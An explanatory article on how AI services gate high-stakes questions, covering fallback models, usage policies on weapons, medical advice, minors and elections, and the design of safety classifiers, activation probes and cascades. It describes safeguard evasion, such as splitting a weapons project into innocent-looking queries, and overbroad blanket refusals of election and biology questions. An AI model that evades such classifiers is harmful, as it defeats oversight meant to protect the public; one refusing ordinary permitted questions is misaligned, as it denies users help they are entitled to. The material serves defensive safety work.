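# How AI systems decide which high-stakes subjects to answer automatically

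## What does it mean to gate answers by their stakes?

Companies that deploy AI systems seldom let them treat every subject alike. A chatbot may explain a grammar rule immediately but refuse a question about a virus, pass it to a different model, or answer it only for users whose identity the company has checked. The gate is the part of the system that decides whether to answer a query automatically or handle it another way. Gates usually apply one rule to each domain, or subject area, such as virology or prescription renewal. Domains get separate rules because their stakes differ. The stakes are how much harm a wrong or misused answer could do, counting how severe the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it.

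### One query, from arrival to response

Suppose a patient attaches a laboratory report to a chat with Claude Fable 5, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026, and asks what a raised liver enzyme means. The request goes to both Fable 5 and a topic classifier, a smaller model that estimates whether a text belongs to a gated domain. Developers train the classifier on examples of allowed and disallowed content. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results. The attached report could therefore trigger the gate even if the question alone would not.

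In the usual design, the classifier produces a score and the gate compares it with a threshold. If the score is below the threshold, Fable 5 answers. If it is above, the system re-runs the request on a fallback, a different and usually less capable model, which for biology is Claude Opus 5. The patient sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the response names the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with Opus until the patient switches back.

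Programmers who build on the model see the same parts under their technical names. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a response that includes a refusal marker, the category of the classifier that fired ("bio" in this case) and, if the programmer has set one up, the fallback model that took over. The refusal can arrive before the first word or partway through an answer. Anthropic distinguishes a classifier's block from a refusal by the model itself, which may decline for other policy reasons when no classifier has fired.

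The handling of this patient's question about a liver enzyme depended on the date, because Anthropic changed the gate while the stakes of the question stayed the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so the question would very likely have gone to the weaker model. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower classifier and said users should see far fewer fallbacks in areas such as interpreting lab results. For Opus 5.5, a separate model with similar biology classifiers, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists questions about lab results among those users can still ask.

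Fallback is only one of the things that can happen to a query:

- The system answers in full, which is what happens to most queries.
- The system gives a partial answer: Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, asks for basic safety information whenever a life is at risk, even if the model can go no further.
- Another model answers, as Opus 5 does for Fable 5.
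- The user gets verified access, a looser gate for people whose identity and purpose the company has checked, as in Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.
- A person takes over, as Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend for a clinical assistant, which should escalate to a clinician.
- The system refuses and the refusal stands, as when someone asks a Claude model to reproduce its internal reasoning, a category for which Anthropic recommends no fallback.

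### How to count stakes

The three-part definition of stakes is older than chatbots. The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a guide for businesses, defines a severe impact by how grave it is (scale), how many people it affects (scope), and how far they can be restored to their earlier situation ("irremediable character"). Financial compensation counts only to the extent that it achieves that restoration. *Article 7* of the EU AI Act includes similar criteria among those the European Commission must weigh before adding a use to the law's list of high-risk systems. Under the article, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. Anthropic applies much the same criteria to single answers rather than to whole businesses or systems.

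An answer can rate high on one component of stakes and low on another. If a chatbot wrongly tells the patient that the liver result is normal, it harms one person, but that person may skip a follow-up appointment and lose months of treatment that a later correction can't restore. Usable instructions for making a virus more transmissible could harm a great many people. If a chatbot gives the wrong opening time for a restaurant, somebody walks there for nothing. A gate based only on the number of people affected would let both the liver question and the restaurant question through.

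Any gate has to take probability into account, although it is not part of the definition. Most people who ask about a dangerous subject mean no harm, and the system usually cannot check. Anthropic's constitution suggests imagining that 1,000 different users send the same message, then choosing the response that is best across all of them. If the message asks which household chemicals are dangerous to combine, most senders are curious or careful and the information is easy to find, so the model can explain what not to mix. Other tasks are so dangerous that the model should decline even if only one sender in 1,000, or in a million, could use them to hurt others. The model can also help when most senders mean ill, if the harm they could do is small or the benefit to everyone else is large. The constitution adds that an unhelpful response is never automatically the safe choice.

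Abbas and colleagues put the same weighing into arithmetic and address whether a failure can be priced, which the verbal definitions leave open. If a system wrongly issues a refund in 2% of requests and each mistake costs $50, the expected loss is 0.02 × $50, or $1 per request, which an operator can compare with the cost of more checking. No price is defensible for a severe clinical error, so the framework sets a ceiling on the probability of such failures, written p ≤ ε, and the operator must design within it. No amount of money or time saved elsewhere justifies raising that ceiling.

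### Three reasons to gate

A developer may gate a subject because the user could misuse a correct answer, because the answer could be wrong and hurt the user, or because the user is in distress. Medical questions can raise any of these worries.

Anthropic gated biology questions on Fable 5 to prevent misuse, because it judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. But much biological knowledge is dual use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and a request for help with that sort of work looks much the same whoever sends it. Anthropic's first classifier had a wide safety margin, a band of probably harmless queries that a developer stops on purpose to miss fewer harmful ones. Ordinary health questions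 like our patient's fell within that margin.

A wrong or incomplete answer can also harm a user who asks in good faith. Google shows model-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary search results. The Independent reports that the Guardian, in an investigation, searched for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and got a summary that did not account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Experts warned that seriously ill people could conclude that their results were normal. Google then removed the summary for that query, and Gizmodo found short excerpts from traditional search results in its place. Removing the summary is also a crude form of gating, since it stops the model from answering certain wordings of a question.

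Distress depends more on the person than on the subject. A patient who writes that a liver result leaves nothing to live for needs a different response from one who asks the same medical question without distress. OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, whichever model the user had picked. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog that the switch is temporary and applies message by message. OpenAI also keeps short notes on earlier conversations for rare, high-risk situations, because warning signs can be too faint to notice in a single conversation.

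These reasons call for different handling. Anthropic sends a suspect biology query to a weaker model because that model can give an attacker less help. Doing the same to prevent wrong answers would make little sense, since a weaker model is, if anything, more likely to get the liver question wrong. OpenAI moves distressed users to a model that it considers more careful.

### Two practices that look similar

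A language model may decline to answer because it does not know the answer or because answering would be unsafe. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls the first epistemic abstention and the second safety refusal. The two can look identical to the user. When someone asks Fable 5 for laboratory steps that would make a virus spread more easily, the gate stops the request because the model might answer it well. Anthropic says Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

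The literature does not always distinguish gating by stakes from plain abstention. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses "abstention" for both. In its scheme, a system rates whether the query is answerable, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the query and response fit human values, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and abstains fully if any rating is 0. Gating against misuse falls under the human values rating. Gating against error is harder to separate from plain abstention because both depend on how confident the model is, but gating also takes into account how confident it needs to be. A 90% chance of being right is plenty for a question about a film but may be far too little for one about a drug dose.

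Cost routing, the other practice that people confuse with gating, sends easy queries to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model to save money. In *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026), for example, an algorithm splits multiple-choice questions between a small, fast model and a larger one that reasons at length. The algorithm keeps the share of wrong answers under a chosen limit, and it used 12–19% less computation than a random split with the same error rate. It counts every wrong answer as one error, whatever the question is about.

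Abbas and colleagues argue that a router should consider the consequence of being wrong as well as its probability. They imagine an assistant that receives a request to rewrite a meeting note, a question about a supplier's return policy, and a query about whether to execute an account action on a customer's behalf. The account action may be the easiest of the three to put into words, so a router that looks only at difficulty could give it to the cheapest model. Yet a mistake there means an unauthorised action, while a botched meeting note takes somebody a minute to rewrite. Routing by difficulty and routing by stakes are easy to confuse because they can use the same machinery. Turley's statement likens ChatGPT's safety routing to the way the product already routes questions that need extra thinking.

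### Counting a gate's mistakes

A confusion table counts the two ways a gate can be right and the two ways it can be wrong. The table below covers 1,000 invented queries to a biology gate, of which 20 should be stopped and 980 are harmless.

| | Deserves to be stopped | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate stops it | 16 true positives | 49 false positives | 65 |
| Gate lets it through | 4 false negatives | 931 true negatives | 935 |
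| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

When Fable 5 launched, a patient's lab results went to a weaker model. This was a false positive, a harmless query that the gate stopped. After Google removed its liver summaries, there were still false negatives, queries that a gate should have stopped but let through. Android Authority reports that a search for "lft reference range" still brought up the same faulty summary.

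Recall is the share of queries the gate should stop that it does stop, which in the table is 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless queries it stops, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of stopped queries that should have been stopped, 16 of 65, or about 25%. A gate that stops only 5% of harmless queries can still be wrong about three of every four queries it stops, because harmless queries are so much more common. Overall accuracy does not show this problem. The gate in the table handles 94.7% of queries correctly, but a gate that stopped nothing would score 98%.

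Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. Suppose the developer lowers it, and the gate now stops 19 of the 20 risky queries but also 196 of the harmless ones. Recall rises to 95%, the false positive rate to 20%, and precision falls to about 9%. Google's guidance for developers describes this inverse relationship between precision and recall as common, and advises favouring recall when false negatives are the more serious error. The stakes determine how serious a false negative is.

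All of these figures depend on who classifies the outcomes. Anthropic counts a false positive when a classifier fires on content its rules don't cover, but the rules do cover dual-use virology. If a vaccine researcher asks such a question and it goes to Opus 5, the company counts that as a correct stop, even though the researcher meant no harm and got a weaker answer.

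## Which subjects are gated, and who decides?

Developers usually gate a subject for one of four reasons: somebody could use an answer to cause a catastrophe, giving the advice normally requires a professional licence, the user may be especially vulnerable, or the subject is politically sensitive. The first three match the worries about misuse, error and distress fairly closely. Political subjects add another worry, because a company can get into trouble over an election answer even when the answer is right. Companies make most of these decisions and can reverse them at any time, though public authorities have begun to make some too.

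OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect in their current form on November 20, 2026, have a clause for each of the four subjects. The clauses forbid certain uses of OpenAI's services. A gate works on queries, and a company can forbid a use without building a gate to stop it.

### Weapons

The weapons clause forbids anyone from using OpenAI's services to develop, procure or use weapons, whether conventional, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive. It has no exemption for qualified professionals. OpenAI can lift some of its restrictions for specific partners after reviewing who they are, what they propose to do and which safeguards they have. Each exception covers only the partner and use it reviewed.

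Read literally, the clause does not prohibit most questions about weapons. A student who asks how the Manhattan Project was organised isn't developing a weapon, and neither is a vaccine researcher who asks how a virus enters a cell. Whether the clause applies depends on the user's purpose, which a single query rarely reveals. A developer who wants to enforce such a rule automatically therefore has to gate something a classifier can detect, usually the topic, and accept that this will block many harmless queries. Anthropic accepted this when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked.

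### Advice that needs a licence

OpenAI revised the licence clause in its policy of October 29, 2025, prohibiting "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. ChatGPT continued to answer medical questions. Baker Donelson, a US law firm, told organisations that the tools would work as before and that people could still ask for legal, medical and financial advice. The firm read the revision as an attempt to limit OpenAI's liability for what the model writes. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* similarly describes disclaimers about legal advice as one way that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic shift liability to others.

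The November 2026 version is aimed at people who build or offer AI tools that give *others* tailored advice of this kind. It also forbids them to suggest that the AI holds professional credentials. Under the old wording, it was arguable whether a tenant who asked ChatGPT if an eviction notice was valid was breaking the rules. The new clause clearly does not cover that tenant, but it does cover a start-up that sells tenants an eviction chatbot with no lawyer involved. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), the company's summary of the changes, does not mention the licence clause by name and says only that OpenAI clarified "requirements for high-stakes uses".

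A topic classifier couldn't enforce either version, because the tenant's question reads the same whether it comes from the tenant or through the start-up's app, and nothing in the text shows whether a lawyer will check the answer.

Google also lets its AI answer health questions, with conditions. Google's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), a compliance plan written for Brazil's electoral court, describes how its ranking systems give extra weight to a page's reliability for "your money or your life" queries, Google's name for searches on especially important topics. In AI Overviews and similar features, Google also prohibits medical content that contradicts scientific or medical consensus, though such content can still appear in the ordinary list of links.

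The liver summaries that Google removed after the Guardian's investigation in January 2026 show that a consensus rule can miss misleading omissions. A normal range that ignores the patient's age or sex may not contradict any medical authority, but it can still mislead a sick person.

### Vulnerable users

Some subjects are open to adults but closed to children. OpenAI's policy prohibits exposing minors to graphic self-harm, sexual or violent content, though an adult novelist can work on a bloody battle scene with ChatGPT. The policy also prohibits promoting unhealthy dieting or exercise to minors, shaming their appearance, and encouraging dangerous challenges.

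In March 2026 OpenAI published a set of teen safety policies for outside developers, written as prompts, meaning instructions that a developer can give to a model. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026), the first release covered six areas:

- graphic violent content
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
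- romantic or violent roleplay
- age-restricted goods and services

OpenAI called the policies a starting point and said they did not reflect the full extent of its internal safeguards. The policies list topics, but whether they apply depends on the user's age, so a gate that applies them has to estimate both topic and age. A mistake about age does as much damage as a mistake about topic, because even a perfect topic classifier won't help a child whom the system takes for an adult.

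Users can also be vulnerable when they ask about a subject that nobody has gated. Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, a review by a US non-profit that rates technology for families, gave its lowest rating to AI Overviews and AI Mode (the chatbot built into Google's search page). Both features missed clear signs of suicidal thinking in its tests, reinforced signs of psychosis and mania, and validated disordered eating. The reviewers were especially worried because the features are on children's personal and school devices and nobody can turn them off. A child in that state may be asking about homework or food, so a list of forbidden subjects would not catch the conversation, and a company that relied on one would wrongly conclude that its gate was working.

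### Elections

Google's limits on election questions are the clearest case of a company closing a whole subject because it is politically sensitive. In December 2023, Google announced that it would restrict election-related queries in Gemini, its chatbot. In 2024 it extended the restrictions to other products, including AI Overviews. TechCrunch reported that the restrictions would apply in every market where elections were taking place. Google's team in India said it was acting "out of an abundance of caution on such an important topic".

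The gate was very broad. Tech Monitor asked Gemini whether Joe Biden should win a second term and how to register to vote in the UK. Gemini replied to both that it was still learning how to answer and that the user could try Google Search. The Decoder's *Google and Microsoft (rightly) lack confidence in their AI chatbots* reported that Gemini also would not confirm that Biden had won in 2020, and that Google said Gemini avoided all election results worldwide. On US election day in November 2024, Fortune (2024) found Gemini still declining to discuss elections or political figures and pointing people to Google Search, where they could find the information.

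OpenAI's political clause instead prohibits campaigning, lobbying, election interference and efforts to discourage people from voting, but it does not restrict ordinary voters' questions.

By 2026 Google had largely changed course. Laurie Richardson, its vice president for trust and safety, announced tools in AI Mode, AI Overviews and the Gemini app that would give people polling locations, registration deadlines and live results from the Associated Press. Richardson's *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (2026) mentions new limits on misleading election images but none on answering questions. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, using registration and voting data that Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials. Anthropic used more than 200 prompts, each in three variations, to test whether Claude would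 search the web when asked about the midterms.

Companies began allowing chatbots to answer election questions even though errors remained a problem. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions on news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The study also found that election answers failed 90% of the time, but that figure combines accuracy with bias and choice of sources, so it is a weaker measure of whether a voter would be misinformed. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study that found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers incomplete or outdated. A wrong registration deadline can prevent someone from voting, which can't be remedied once the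 polls have closed. Developers are betting that live official data will reduce such errors enough to make answering better than refusing.

### The missing winner of 2020

On October 28, 2026, six days before the midterms, people noticed that Google's AI Mode named the winners of the 2016 and 2024 presidential elections but not the winner in 2020. Bickerton (2026), in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*, describes screenshots in which AI Mode named Donald Trump as the 2016 winner but referred a person asking about 2020 to the Federal Election Commission. The writer Charles C. Mann asked about 2020 and 2024 about a minute apart, changing only the year, and AI Mode answered only the 2024 question. When Katz (2026), in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, asked both AI Mode and the Gemini app who won in 2020, the Gemini app named Biden.

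Google said its systems check election answers against news articles or Associated Press data for recent elections and against historical records for older ones. It said there had been a "technical gap" with 2020 that also affected the 2022 Senate races. By that evening, AI Mode was naming Biden again.

Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, offers a plausible reading of this statement, which is that the checking broke and the system deflected the question because it could not check the answer. If so, AI Mode had a gate that let election answers through only after verification, which is more sensible than the blanket refusal of 2024. But this does not explain why people who connected through Canada or Taiwan got a straight answer, and Google did not say why. Molloy's larger complaint is that nobody outside the company can tell a fault from a deliberate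 rule. Zeke Hausfather, a San Francisco writer, had already assumed it was deliberate and called it a "political intervention".

### A rule written by a court

Google imposed and relaxed its election limits on its own authority. In Brazil, the electoral court set the limits. The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), issued in March, bars companies that offer AI systems from ranking, recommending or prioritising candidates and parties. The systems may not express an electoral preference or recommend a vote, and the ban holds even if the user asks. The same provision bans both sexual images of candidates and election advertising that amounts to political violence against women.

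The ban doesn't stop a chatbot from explaining how to register, when the polls open or what a candidate has proposed. Its limits are less clear, because it also covers any "indirect" favouring or disfavouring. A chatbot that answers a question about corruption by listing one candidate's convictions has stated facts, but it might well be accused of disfavouring that candidate.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who consulted Claude about the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude linked to voter guides and described each race in detail, which a Brazilian chatbot could also do. But it also advised the voter to choose the incumbent, Karen Bass, over City Council member Nithya Raman, which would break the rule in a Brazilian race.

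Companies were slow to comply. The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reported in April, six months before the presidential election, that chatbots were still telling Brazilians who the best candidate was. Google's compliance plan says it can block such answers by using classifiers to sort prompts into categories and withholding the output when a category is restricted. The plan also says that Gemini should not promote one side of a controversial political question, and that it offers several perspectives on subjective matters unless the user asks for a particular one. The court's rule is stricter on this last point, because it makes no exception for a user who wants an opinion.

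### Topic, use or decision

These rules govern different things, and a topic classifier can directly apply only the rules about topics. To apply the others, the gate needs information that isn't in the classifier's estimate.

OpenAI's policy also prohibits automating high-stakes actions without human review in twelve areas, including housing, employment, credit, insurance, medicine and migration. The prohibition covers decisions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. A question about how lenders assess an application and an instruction to reject one both concern credit, but the prohibition covers only the instruction. The EU AI Act's high-risk list also consists of uses rather than subjects.

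| Rule | What it governs | What a gate needs to know besides the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Google's election limits of 2024 | A topic | The user's country |
| Brazil's ban on voting advice | A task within a topic | Whether the answer recommends or favours anyone |
| OpenAI's rules for minors | A topic, for some users | The user's age |
| OpenAI's weapons clause | A use | The user's purpose |
| OpenAI's licence clause | A use | Who is offering the tool, and whether a professional is involved |
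| OpenAI's clause on high-stakes actions | A decision | What will happen as a result, and whether a person reviews it |

A company can find out how its models are used by asking developers. According to its policy changelog, OpenAI required developers to register their applications until November 2022, when it switched to monitoring for violations with a mix of automated and manual methods. The change was reasonable for a company with a rapidly growing number of customers, but it meant judging uses more from traffic and less from what developers had declared in advance. OpenAI still requires prior approval in a few cases, including national security work and services that give third parties direct access to its models.

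Lawyers and policy staff tend to write rules about purposes, professions and consequences, because the harm depends on them. Engineers then have to find a feature of the text that correlates with the harm, and the subject is the easiest one to find. This difference causes most of the gap between the rules and the gates.

### Should the line follow the subject or the task?

The case for gating by subject is that people can predict the rule and outsiders can check it. In 2024, a voter who asked Gemini about any election soon learned to look elsewhere. A journalist could test the rule by typing in a few election questions, and refusals were clearly deliberate because Google had announced the policy. In October 2026, Google was answering far more questions but had not published its rule for when to answer. Outsiders could show that AI Mode treated the 2020 election differently from the 2024 election,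 but they could not establish why.

A rule based on subject is also hard to evade by lying, because it doesn't depend on the reason a user gives for asking. This matters most for weapons, where an attacker has a strong incentive to pose as a student or a vaccine researcher.

However, a single subject can include both trivial and grave questions. Tech Monitor's two election queries asked Gemini to take sides in a presidential race and to explain how to fill in a form. Gemini refused both, though the government publishes the correct answer to the second and wants people to find it. Gating by subject can also miss dangerous conversations, because a child in crisis may never mention a gated subject. Somebody also has to decide which subjects are too sensitive to discuss, which is itself a political choice when the subject is politics.

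Defenders of gating can reply that a rule may restrict particular tasks rather than whole subjects. Brazil's rule permits help with registering to vote but forbids help with choosing a candidate, so it doesn't hinder anyone who wants to vote. A similar rule for medicine would let a model explain what a liver enzyme is but not tell a patient to stop taking a drug.

A rule defined by task can also be checked, as long as somebody publishes it. ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026), a study by a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro, examines how ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Grok and other systems answer the question "who should I vote for?" The institute tested them in March 2026, before the court's rule took effect, and again in May, about two months after it did. It could build the comparison around one question because the rule names the task it forbids. This weakens the claim that only rules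 defined by subject can be audited. Google's trouble in October 2026 came from an unpublished rule, which would have been no easier to inspect if it had been defined by subject.

Recognising tasks is the harder problem. "Which candidate would do most to lower my rent?" looks like a factual question, but most honest answers amount to a recommendation. Users can also break a forbidden task into permitted ones. A Brazilian voter could ask for each candidate's position on five issues, describe their own views, and then ask which list is the closest match. Answering that last question effectively recommends a candidate, but a classifier that checks one message at a time may classify it as only a request to compare lists.

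If a voter gets an AI system to give a recommendation its rules forbid, the harm is small and the voter asked for it. But someone who splits a weapons project into ordinary-looking laboratory questions could do large-scale harm that no later correction would undo. The argument for gating by subject is strongest where one missed query could be catastrophic. It is much weaker for elections and everyday medicine, where most questions are harmless and people lose something each time a gate blocks them.

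## How does a system recognise a risky subject?

A classifier that screens for weapons questions has to miss very few of them, and it has to use little compute because it checks every message. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published designs and test results for such classifiers. In both companies' systems, a fast classifier checks all traffic, and a slower, more accurate one checks only what the first one flags.

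### From a written policy to a classifier

Developers train a language model to recognise risky subjects. The simplest alternative, a list of forbidden words, would block a history essay about the anthrax letters of 2001 and miss any dangerous question that used ordinary laboratory vocabulary. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains such a model.

Anthropic starts with a written policy that lists permitted and restricted kinds of content in plain English. It calls this policy a constitution, though it is a different document from Claude's own constitution. In the published example on chemical weapons, the permitted list includes naming common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. The restricted list includes how to acquire restricted chemicals, purify them and scale up their production.

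The permitted list matters as much as the restricted one. A classifier trained only on examples of restricted biology could easily learn to treat any mention of biology as suspect, and it would then flag the patient's question about a liver enzyme. Sharma and colleagues call the permitted categories essential for limiting needless refusals, and they later lengthened that list substantially to reduce false positives.

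Next the developers need examples of each category. Few people ask a chatbot how to purify a nerve agent, so real traffic contains few examples, and Anthropic generates them instead. It uses a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to decline harmful requests, to write queries that span every category in the policy, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes answers that are really refusals, since labelling these "harmful" would teach the classifier to treat refusals as harmful. The researchers then translate and paraphrase the examples, which encourages the classifier to learn what a text means rather than how it is worded. They also add simulated attacks and a large pool of ordinary harmless conversations, which came from contractors and not from Claude's users.

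The developers then fine-tune a language model on these examples, which means they continue training an existing model until it gives the right label. A small model takes less computing power to run, but in Anthropic's experiments, larger classifiers generally caught more attacks at the same false positive rate. So did classifiers trained with more data or with more ways of rewriting the examples.

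The result is a score, which a system can act on only once somebody has set a threshold. Sharma and colleagues calibrated their thresholds partly on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, and OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that look harmful. They tried many combinations of thresholds and discarded any that blocked too much harmless text. On WildChat's longer conversations, for example, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the false positive rate. From the remaining combinations, they chose the one that caught the most attacks. How strict such limits should be depends on the stakes and on how rare risky queries are, and the training method doesn't determine it.

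Those choices can greatly change how much traffic the same method refuses. Anthropic's first prototype, built mainly for robustness, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it impossible to deploy. An improved version covering the same subjects refused about 1.74%. A third version, whose policy covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. It still blocked more than 95% of attacks that differed from those in its training data, while the model, relying on its own training, blocked only 14% of them.

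### Prompt, output or the whole exchange

A classifier that reads only the prompt can stop a request before the main model writes anything, but it has to predict what the answer will contain. The same vague question might produce a textbook paragraph or a usable procedure. A classifier that reads only the output scores the text the user would actually receive, but that text can be hard to interpret without the question. For example, "Double the amount and leave it overnight" could be a step in a bread recipe or in making something dangerous.

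Anthropic's 2025 system used one classifier of each kind. The main model shows its answer as it writes, so the output classifier had to check the answer in real time. At every token (a word or a piece of one), the classifier estimated the probability that the *finished* answer would be harmful, and if the estimate passed the threshold, the system cut the answer off. The system can't reverse a decision to stop, so by the end of training the researchers were grading the classifier on its highest estimate so far instead of its latest one, which penalised even momentary false alarms.

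Each classifier added protection. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the human testers' attempts against different set-ups. About 16% drew a detailed harmful answer from a model with no safety training. Safety training reduced this only to about 14%. With the input classifier it fell to 2%, and with both classifiers to 0.5%.

The two classifiers still worked separately, and further testing showed that this left gaps. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It reads the prompt first, then scores the reply in small batches of tokens as the main model produces them, using the prompt as context each time. This didn't need a new training method, because the researchers ran their usual input classifier on the whole exchange.

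Testers then found about half as many serious failures per attempt: 2 in 226,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the pair of classifiers. Two is a small number to base a rate on. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, although the researchers doubt that this difference affected the comparison much. The clearer drawback was that the safeguard's computing costs rose by half, because a larger model had replaced the small output classifier and had to read every reply.

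### Reading the main model's activations

A classifier doesn't have to read text at all. When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The model uses them to work out the next token and would otherwise discard them. They carry a good deal of information about what the text is about, and a linear probe extracts it with one line of arithmetic:

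p = sigmoid(W·activations + b)

W is a list of learned weights, one for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds together the results and a constant, b. The total, z, is called a logit and can be any number. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 4 gives 0.98 and a logit of −3 gives 0.05. Training finds the W and b that best separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

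The probability can change sharply from one token to the next. Suppose a student is writing about the treaty that bans chemical weapons, and the name of a nerve agent raises the logit to 4 while the tokens around it are at −3. A gate that acted on single tokens would stop the essay, because that token's probability of 0.98 is above any sensible threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits over a window of 16 tokens before applying the sigmoid. With fifteen tokens at −3 and one at 4, the average is about −2.6 and the probability only 0.07. A passage that actually gives instructions keeps the logits high throughout, and if all sixteen are at 2, the probability is 0.88. Once the probe is in use, the researchers replace the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the system then has to store only one number.

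Another difficulty in training a probe to work on unfinished text is that each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe must give a score at every token. Two exchanges might open with the same harmless paragraph about how cells make proteins, with only one going on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that paragraph as harmless in the dangerous exchange and as harmful in the other, so the probe would settle on 0.5, which is too high for a harmless paragraph. The fix is to weight the penalty at each token in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the averaged logit and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless then count for almost nothing, so its score can stay low through the opening and rise when the danger appears. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange still gets a heavy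 penalty, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to end the answer. In tests, the averaging and the weighting each reduced the share of attacks that got through, and using both worked best.

Probes need very little computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate model, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma, needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Yet on about 7,000 exchanges testers had written to extract weapons information, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 beat the smaller of two fine-tuned classifiers and almost matched the larger one.

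Probes have drawbacks too. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the fine-tuned classifiers did, which is the error that researchers and students would notice. Developers also have to train a new probe for every model, because activations mean different things in different models. United Nations University's *From ‘Catching Bad Words’ to ‘Understanding Bad Intent’* points out that a business that reaches a model only through another company's programming interface has no access to the activations, so it can build its own exchange classifier but not a probe.

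### How the cascade works

In a cascade, the first classifier only flags exchanges for a closer check and doesn't refuse any itself. It can therefore raise many false alarms without users noticing, and a weak model that uses little compute is good enough.

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two ordinary classifiers, the first about a third the size of the second and using about a third of the computing. The first read all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the second. For every 100 units of computing the larger classifier would have used to read all traffic, the cascade used about 33 on the first stage and 10 on the second, so the first stage accounted for about 77% of the total. The exchange classifier used 5.4 times as much computing as the whole cascade. Much of that difference came from the newer model behind the second stage and the engineering improvements that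 accompanied it, which together reduced computing threefold even without a first stage.

Since the first stage was now the main expense, the researchers replaced it with a probe. In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, an exchange goes through these steps:

1. While Sonnet reads the prompt and writes its reply, the probe scores the activations at each token.
2. If the score stays under the first threshold, nothing else happens and the user gets the full answer.
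3. If the score crosses it, the system sends the exchange to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.
4. The system combines the two logits, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. If the combined score is too high, it stops the answer.

Keeping the probe's score in the final decision helps because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Scores from the probe and a fine-tuned classifier agreed less closely than scores from two fine-tuned classifiers, and pairing the probe with a classifier let fewer attacks through than any other pairing. The researchers picked the best weighting for each pair on the same data they used to compare the pairs, which slightly inflates the results. But averaging the two logits did almost as well, so the finding doesn't depend on the choice of weighting.

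Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, scoring real traffic alongside the existing safeguards. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of it. The system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, so it would have refused 50 of every 100,000 queries.

| Design | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Serious failures per 1,000 test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
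|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

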